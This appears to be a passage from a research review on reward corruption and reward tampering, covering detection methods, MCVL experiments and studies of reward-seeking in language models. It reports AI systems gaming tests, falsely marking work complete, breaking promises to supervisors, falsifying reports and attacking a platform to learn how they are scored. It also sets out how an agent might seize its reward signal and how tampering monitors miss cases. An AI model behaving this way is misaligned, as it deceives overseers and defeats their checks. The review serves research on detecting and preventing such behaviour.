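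Few real tasks let an agent collect reward by standing still. For tasks that don't, Everitt and colleagues define a quantiliser that chooses among whole policies and ensures that those policies earn their reward in different states. They say it needs too much data and computation to be practical. They are fairly hopeful about the boat race, where circling in the lagoon scored only about 20 per cent more than winning. A quantiliser could accept the lower score and choose from a large range of winning policies.

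### Looking for sudden jumps in reward

Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, try to identify corrupt states from the observed rewards. They assume that true reward changes smoothly, so the true rewards of any two states can't differ by more than the distance between them, which the designers supply. A corrupt state stands out because its observed reward differs from those of many other states by more than this limit.

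Their algorithm counts the violations for each state and starts with the state that has the most. It marks that state as corrupt, removes it from the comparison and moves on to the next. It stops when it reaches a state with no violations left. They prove that this finds exactly the corrupt states if every corrupt state has more violations with honest states than any honest state has in total.

One test grid is five by five, with a goal worth 10 in one corner. The true reward falls gradually to 6 on the far edges. Two other corners have a true reward of 6 but give a reading of 11. Each is next to a square worth 7, so the readings differ by 4 over a distance of 1. Across all pairs of squares, each corrupt corner breaks the rule with eight others, while no uncorrupted square breaks it with more than two. The algorithm removes both corners, and no violations remain.

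The agent then replaces each corrupt reading with the lowest value that the honest squares allow. For these corners that is 6, which happens to be the true reward. A standard learner went straight to a corrupt corner and observed a reward of 73, but its true reward was only 48. The agent using the algorithm earned a true reward of 64, the best possible, but needed about 1.8 times as many training episodes as a learner that could see the true rewards.

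The method also succeeded on a second grid that broke its assumptions. The best path on that grid has to cross a corrupt square, and the true reward isn't smooth, because two of the corrupt squares have a true reward of 6 but lie next to one worth 9.

This approach needs no safe states, no limit on the number of corrupt states and no second source of data. But designers have to build a lot of knowledge about reward into the distance measure. In chess, a single move can turn an even position into a won one, so the true reward jumps from 0 to 1. If designers measured distance in moves, the approach would flag this genuine jump as suspicious. To avoid this, they would have to place won positions far from all the others, which means knowing in advance which positions are won. The approach would also miss a fault that raises the reward readings gradually over a whole region.

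### Random errors are easier to handle

Much of the recent work on corrupted reward studies errors that occur at random. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), the learner's reward at each step has a less than 50% chance of being replaced by one that an adversary has chosen. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) extends this to false information about the next state. Under these rules, a learner that keeps returning to the same state will collect mostly genuine rewards there, whereas the robot in the shower never receives a genuine reward.

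A similar threshold appears when developers train language models with a verifier, a program that marks answers as right or wrong. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that the outcome depends on the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. The model learns if the difference is positive, learning stalls if it is zero, and wrong answers take over if it is negative. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) considers a verifier that reverses all the grades in a group of answers with probability p. On average, this multiplies each learning step by 1 − 2p, so with p = 0.2 the model still moves in the right direction, at 60 per cent of the normal rate. The paper adds that this scaling doesn't hold for faulty verifiers in general.

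Averages can also hide a systematic fault. Suppose a verifier accepts 90 per cent of correct programs and 10 per cent of ordinary wrong ones, but always accepts a program that just prints the outputs its tests check for. While such programs are rare, the average reward for correct programs stays well above the average for wrong ones. But each such program earns a reward of 1, compared with an average of 0.9 for a correct program, so training favours them as soon as the model starts producing them.

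Two other papers from 2026 come closer to the problem in the 2017 model. In *Learning to Trust Experience*, an agent uses its own learning to judge how far to trust its feedback. It learned more steadily than a standard agent, even when the corruption affected only one region of states. But within that region, the agent still received the true reward 70 per cent of the time. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* lets an adversary reverse human judgements after seeing them, and the learner can't ask for the same judgement twice. The learner knows the maximum number of reversals, but someone has to supply that number, as with q.

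### Would an agent test whether its goal is the signal?

The agents discussed so far all had a true reward to find, but Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent might not see a corrupted reading as corrupted. They imagine a box that displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how well the world is going. A camera reads the display and sends the number to the agent as its reward. The agent can hypothesize either that its reward equals the number on the box or that it equals the number the camera reads. In normal use, the two numbers always agree.

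Suppose an agent's reward comes from a camera pointed at a box that displays a number. One hypothesis is that the reward is the number on the box, and another is that it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6, the first hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the second predicts 1. The camera sends a 1. Any such test will favor the second hypothesis, because the agent's only evidence is what the camera sends.

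A long future makes the test attractive even if the agent doubts that it will succeed. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by honest work, has 1,000 steps left, and would lose one step's reward by testing. If the second hypothesis is right, it can gain 0.4 at each later step, or about 400 in total. The test therefore raises the agent's expected reward if it gives that hypothesis a probability above 0.6 ÷ 400, or 0.15 per cent. An agent that cared about only one step after the test would never run it, and Cohen and colleagues discuss such short-sightedness as a possible remedy. They also consider quantilisation, imitation of people, aversion to risk and inverse reinforcement learning, and have concerns about each.

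The 2016 check would rule out this test, just as it would rule out the fake chessboard, if the agent could foresee the result and gave little weight to utility functions that assign value to the camera's reading.

The argument assumes that the agent comes up with the second hypothesis, isn't strongly biased against it, and can test it without giving up much. An agent that has seen only chess positions may be strongly biased against it. "Reward comes from winning" is a simple rule, while a rule about the memory of the computer that records the wins requires a model of a computer, which the agent has never needed.

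A more basic objection is that trained agents may not pursue reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reinforcement learners do not, in general, optimise reward. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these may come to aim at something else. An agent could then understand how to seize its reward signal and not want to, just as Hibbard does not want to take methamphetamine. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion, cites the essayist Gwern for the opposite view, that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward. For example, an agent that has to master one unfamiliar video game after another can succeed only by working out where the points come from.

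A note added to the first essay in 2023 limits its objection to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without having it plan with a model of the world. The objection therefore doesn't cover the agents in the 2016 paper, which predict their future rewards and choose actions based on those predictions.

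## Has the idea stopped tampering in trained agents?

The easy problem Demski described has a known solution, which is for the agent to judge possible futures by its current reward or utility function. The high numbers that a rewritten function would produce then don't count. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, which are programs that can change any part of their own code.

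### Judging the future by present values

In their 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues compare three agents that can rewrite their utility functions. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the function it will have at that moment. An "ignorant" agent uses its present function but assumes that rewriting the function won't change its later actions. A "realistic" agent also uses its present function but predicts how rewriting the function would affect those actions.

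Suppose a chess-playing agent values a win at 1 and gives each game 0.9 times the weight of the one before. It wins 60 per cent of its games when it tries and none when it doesn't. Winning every game would be worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. The table shows what each agent expects from leaving its utility function alone and from replacing it with one that always returns 1.

| Agent | Leave the function alone | Replace it |
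|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function. The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent, the chess player described earlier, leaves its utility function alone. Hibbard had already shown that such an agent has at least one optimal policy under which it never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that under every optimal policy, it makes only harmless modifications.

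However, they point out in a footnote that the proof doesn't stop the agent from altering the information its utility function receives. If the chess player's present function is "the reward I observe", a program that reports a win after every game is worth 10 by that function too. Judging the future by present values prevents this only if those values concern the game itself.

In Everitt and colleagues' grid of rocks and diamonds, a standard learner changes its reward function to reward both objects, then collects both. An agent that uses its current reward function has no such reason to change it, but it resists correction if it anticipates changes to that function. The learning algorithm may determine whether the agent anticipates them. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning tends to ignore such changes, while some versions of SARSA, a related method that learns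 from the actions the agent actually takes, may anticipate them.

These results describe ideal planners that already have a good utility function. A trained agent has to learn its utility function from observed rewards, so corrupted rewards can change that function before the agent uses it to evaluate anything.

### Deciding which experiences to learn from

Opryshko and colleagues propose Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), which checks new experiences before an agent learns from them. They found plenty of earlier theory about agents that judge the future by their present values, but no practical evaluation of it. MCVL aims to prevent "reward hacking", which they define as a change in behaviour that raises the observed reward and lowers the intended reward. This includes both reward tampering and exploiting badly chosen reward rules.

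MCVL works with learners that store their experience and train on it repeatedly. Each stored item, called a transition, contains a state, an action, the observed reward and the next state. The agent also learns a reward model, which predicts the reward for an action, and a value function, which predicts the total reward that will follow. When a new transition arrives, MCVL does the following:

1. It compares the observed reward with the reward model's prediction. If they are close, it stores the transition.
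2. If they differ, it makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new transition and one without it.
3. It runs both copies from the same starting states and scores their behaviour with the current reward model and value function, which stay fixed during the comparison.
4. It stores the transition if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the transition and resets the environment.

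For a run of n steps, the score is

predicted reward at step 0 + γ × predicted reward at step 1 + … + γⁿ⁻¹ × predicted reward at step n − 1 + γⁿ × predicted value of what follows,

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The suspicious reward can change how a copy behaves, but it doesn't enter the score.

In Opryshko and colleagues' version of rocks and diamonds, each diamond in the goal area gives a reward of 1 per step and each rock gives −1, but a switch makes the agent observe a reward of 10 per step for each rock instead. Suppose one copy of the agent learns from this reward to keep a rock in the goal area for 20 steps, while the other keeps a diamond there. Ignoring γ, the observed rewards total 200 and 20. A reward model trained only on data with the switch off would predict −20 and 20, so MCVL discards the transition.

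Opryshko and colleagues prove that if each copy's score is within ε of the true reward that copy would earn, MCVL rejects any transition that would lower true reward by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. The margin is 2ε because one score may be too high by ε and the other too low by ε.

The error ε depends on the largest error of the reward model, ε_R, and of the value function, ε_Q. If MCVL runs the copies in an exact model of the world and averages over enough runs,

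ε ≤ (1 − γⁿ) ÷ (1 − γ) × ε_R + γⁿ × ε_Q.

Most of the grid experiments used γ = 0.95 and n = 30. With errors of 0.01 in the reward model and 0.5 in the value function, ε is at most about 0.26, so MCVL would reject any loss above about 0.53. For comparison, an agent that earned a reward of 1 at every step would have a discounted total of 20.

The reward model has to be accurate for both copies, which is difficult because the copy that has learned to tamper visits states that may look unlike anything in the early data. The guarantee also covers one transition at a time, so small losses could add up.

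### Seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four small grid worlds and three robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The grid agents used DDQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, and the robots used TD3, a method for continuous movements.

| Task | Intended goal | How the agent can gain extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upward | Keep pressing a cell worth 5, which involves moving the box down |
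| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without using a forbidden cell | Use the cell when no supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | Water tomatoes as they dry out | Use a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Put diamonds in the goal area | Flip the switch and bring rocks |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Hold the arm in a small region for 15 steps to get 50 |
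| Ant | Make a four-legged robot run forward | Hit the ground hard at speed, which triggers a faulty sensor |
| HalfCheetah | Make a cheetah-like robot run forward | Run fast with the front close to the ground, which triggers another faulty sensor |

They trained each agent ten times and compared MCVL with the same learner without the check, an "oracle" trained on the true reward, and an agent that stopped learning after its early training.

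The ordinary learners exploited the extra reward, while MCVL finished close to the oracle in all seven tasks. On HalfCheetah its average was slightly below the oracle's, but within the margin of error. In three of the grid worlds it learned faster than the oracle. On the robot tasks, MCVL did much better than the agent that had stopped learning, so it kept improving while avoiding the exploits.

MCVL also compared well with penalising an agent for straying from a policy known to be safe. Opryshko and colleagues checked whether any strength of penalty would rank the oracle above both the safe policy and the one that exploits the reward. No strength did so in any of the ten Rocks and Diamonds runs, though one version of the penalty worked in all ten Absent Supervisor runs.

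### How much does the check add?

A much simpler agent did almost as well, matching the oracle in five of the seven tasks. It kept the reward model from its early training, ignored every later reward, and continued to improve its behaviour using the model's predictions. This is close to simply judging everything by the agent's current values.

MCVL's advantage was clearest in Absent Supervisor, where the simpler agent's true performance collapsed and nine of its ten runs ended below the oracle's worst run. The simpler agent also did badly in Tomato Watering, but that comparison wasn't fair, because MCVL had help that the simpler agent couldn't use.

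That help matters particularly for reward tampering. The bucket in Tomato Watering changes what the agent perceives, much like the delusion box that Ring and Orseau described. MCVL avoided the bucket only when Opryshko and colleagues provided a model of the world that tracked the real tomatoes, which lets the agent tell a watered tomato from one that only looks watered. But designers who can supply such a model have already solved much of the problem that the 2016 check was meant to get around.

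In the other tasks, MCVL scored the copies by running them in the simulator. A real robot can't try out two possible futures, so it would need a learned model of its surroundings. Opryshko and colleagues tested a learned model only in Box Moving, where it worked as well as the simulator.

A fixed reward model isn't always safe either. In one run of the Ant task, the simpler agent found behaviour for which the model predicted far more reward than the robot could truly earn, and its true performance collapsed. The agent had switched from pursuing the corrupted signal to exploiting mistakes in its own model.

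### Early data, failures and cost

MCVL depends on early data that contain no exploits. Without such data, it behaved like the ordinary learner. In Box Moving, some runs avoided the exploit after 100 steps of training in a safe version of the grid. All of them did after 300 steps, when most had not yet learned the best behaviour in the safe version. A small amount of safe data was therefore enough, but it still had to show what the agent was meant to do.

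Opryshko and colleagues give the boat race as a case where MCVL would fail. If the early data include rewards for hitting targets, the reward model would learn to assign reward to hitting them, and the check would not reject a policy of circling in the lagoon.

Changes to the environment also weakened the check. When Opryshko and colleagues increased the number of supervisors from one to ten, MCVL caught exploits less consistently, even though this changed only the grid's appearance. Removing two walls after the early training had a similar effect. In both cases, the reward model had to make predictions about scenes unlike those it had learned from.

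MCVL's first step can also miss small faults. In the grid worlds, where rewards ran from −1 to 1, MCVL stored any transition whose reward differed from the prediction by less than 0.05, so a fault that raises rewards by less than this never triggers the full comparison. If such a fault grew slowly enough, the reward model could learn each increase before the next one arrived.

For the full comparison, the two copies must be trained long enough to show how a transition would change the agent's behaviour. After a single training step, they still act almost alike. By the time the agent's own behaviour changes, its value function already favours the exploit, so it is too late to use that function to judge the exploit. When the copies were trained too little, MCVL slowed the exploit but didn't stop it.

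Each check therefore takes a lot of computation. With the standard grid settings, checking one suspicious transition takes 10,000 training updates and 1,200 steps of trial runs. The first step keeps the total manageable by skipping most transitions. On the robot tasks, average training times rose as follows.

| Task | Ordinary learner | With MCVL | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 75 minutes | 135 minutes | 1.8 times |
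| Ant | 68 minutes | 206 minutes | 3.0 times |
| HalfCheetah | 65 minutes | 272 minutes | 4.2 times |

### Why this isn't the same as requiring B and C to agree

MCVL's first step resembles the consistency check, because it compares the reward the agent gets with the reward it would expect from an intact signal. In the 2016 design, a mismatch alone rules out an action, whereas MCVL also tests whether learning from the mismatch would make the agent behave worse by its current standards.

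Opryshko and colleagues tested the stricter approach in Box Moving by discarding every transition whose reward differed too much from the prediction. That agent lost useful information and never reached the best performance. They also built a harmless version of the task, in which the unexpected reward of 5 comes from a cell that doesn't interfere with moving the box up. MCVL accepted those transitions, which a rule requiring agreement with the prediction would have rejected, and learned the best behaviour.

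The two methods also act at different times. The 2016 agent avoids an action only if it foresees a mismatch, while MCVL acts after the reward has arrived and controls only what the agent learns. MCVL might therefore handle accidents that nobody foresaw. The household robot with the faulty shower sensor would compare the surprising reading with its old reward model before learning from it, and could discard the reading instead of coming to value the shower. But MCVL doesn't stop the robot from entering the shower in the first place, and it doesn't protect against a single act of tampering that does lasting damage.

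The larger difference is that the 2016 agent spreads its belief over many utility functions and expects to learn from rewards which is right, while MCVL has a single current estimate and resists evidence that would lead it to act against that estimate. Suppose the early data rewarded rocks by mistake, and designers later corrected the signal to reward diamonds. A copy of the agent trained on the correction would collect diamonds, the old reward model would give that behavior a low score, and MCVL would discard the correction as if it were tampering. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poor initial estimate can entrench bad preferences.

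### Comparing the reported score with an independent one

Researchers who train language models often look for tampering by comparing the score an agent receives with separate evidence of whether it succeeded, rather than by comparing two of the agent's beliefs.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) addresses an early version of this problem, called measurement tampering detection. When several measurements all indicate a good outcome, the task is to determine whether it really happened or whether something interfered with the measurements. The paper recommends that researchers build better benchmarks and train agents on the problem directly, and describes much of this work as probably possible with the AI systems of the time.

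By 2026, researchers could track the gap during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, with another language model grading the answers. A panel of other graders provided the independent estimate. The weaker of the two training graders agreed with the panel's majority on 76 to 82 per cent of answers, and the stronger one on 92 per cent.

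With the weak grader, the model's reward diverged from the panel's assessment. Its scores on a separate medical benchmark peaked at training step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gains. With the strong grader, scores were still improving at the end. The gap between reward and the panel's assessment was useful here because the benchmark, which was independent of both graders, confirmed that answers were getting worse with the weak grader.

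A gap on a single task is harder to interpret. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how much better a coding agent does on tests it can see than on hidden ones. One program passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because it handled each feature separately and failed when a test combined them. The gap could come from poor programming rather than an attempt to fool the tests.

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) describes an experiment designed around this ambiguity. An agent has to match orders with delivery records. Its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete, but it can also remove orders from the list or mark them complete without doing the work. A hidden checker measures how many required orders it has actually handled. The table shows three scripted attempts at a task with six orders.

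| What the agent did | Visible score | True progress | Score after undoing any manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on all six orders but got three wrong | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Handled three and marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Handled three and removed the others from the list | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three attempts have a gap of 0.5, and only the last column distinguishes the honest failure from the other two. To calculate it, Kezendirane replayed each attempt and repaired the final state, for example by putting the missing orders back on the list, to see whether the score fell.

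Of 60 attempts by a small language model, 14 used one of the two known tricks. Another 29 were honest failures in which the score was higher than the true progress. A monitor that treated every gap as tampering would have raised at least 29 false alarms and at most 14 correct ones. The 2016 check has the same problem with an agent whose belief about true utility is less accurate than its reward predictions.

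Kezendirane also used language models to judge the attempts. With one prompt, a model with 8 billion parameters caught 13 of the 14 tricks but also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures as tricks. With another prompt, it flagged no honest failures but caught only four tricks. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable model, caught nine tricks with one false alarm. The sample had only 14 tricks, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

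A simple program with two rules did better than any of them, catching all 14 cases of the two tricks with one false alarm, but its rules described exactly those tricks. Neither rule covered a third trick that Kezendirane scripted, in which the agent added easy orders to raise the share it had completed. Gemini usually described this behaviour correctly, but it didn't flag any of the first five cases or any of 25 new ones, even when the prompt defined manipulation as any action that raised the score without real progress.

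The independent estimate can also be wrong. *EvilGenie* (2025) found incorrect programs that passed every test, including the hidden ones. A comparison with hidden tests would show no gap for these programs, just as the consistency check finds no mismatch when both beliefs contain the same error.

### Language models with two conflicting beliefs

These comparisons show whether a score is misleading, but not whether a model was trying to get a high score. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that tries to get a high score will behave the same as one that tries to do what the developers intend. Telling them apart requires a case where the model's belief about what the grader rewards conflicts with its belief about what the developers want.

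Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, created such conflicts deliberately. They trained models on invented news articles, memos and other documents that described what different groups preferred. One copy of a model learned that its grader rewarded a certain way of writing code and that users preferred the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no example to imitate.

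Their measure of reward-seeking is

how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy uses it.

Suppose the style is a compact way of building lists. If one copy uses it 80 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both the grader and the users would have a gap near zero. Changing only the belief about the grader wouldn't have been enough, because a model might assume that users want whatever the grader rewards.

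In the 2016 design's terms, what the grader will reward corresponds to B and what people want corresponds to C. The match is loose, because the models don't hold explicit probabilities for either. But the experiment tests what a trained system does when it expects reward for something people don't want, which is the question that matters for the consistency check.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They tested three features of coding style and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on the study, reports results from 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against all three. When neither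 party was the grader, the gap between the two changed much less.

The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one task, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but can't complete the work without that tool. The table shows how often the earliest and latest versions of the model broke the promise.

| What the model believed | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
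| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version already broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it read any documents, so the main change was that it became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In one example the researchers selected, it recalled that the leadership objected to broken commitments, reasoned that the grader would run tests, then made the promise and broke it. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

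The 2016 agent would refuse an action when it foresaw this kind of conflict, but the late version of o3 could have both beliefs available and still choose the reward. Having both beliefs therefore isn't enough to prevent tampering. The agent's design or training must also make a disagreement between them affect what it does.

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For one style of code, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b model and 86 in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the rise in gpt-oss-120b suggests that it had learned a broader tendency to satisfy its grader.

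Agents can also take extreme steps to find out how they are graded. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how an automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows with training comes from a single run of one family of models. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents and training method many times before models reliably used the new beliefs. If a new model showed no gap, it might not be trying to satisfy its grader, or it might not have learned the beliefs from the documents. The method could stop working if future models recognise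 that someone has planted the beliefs.
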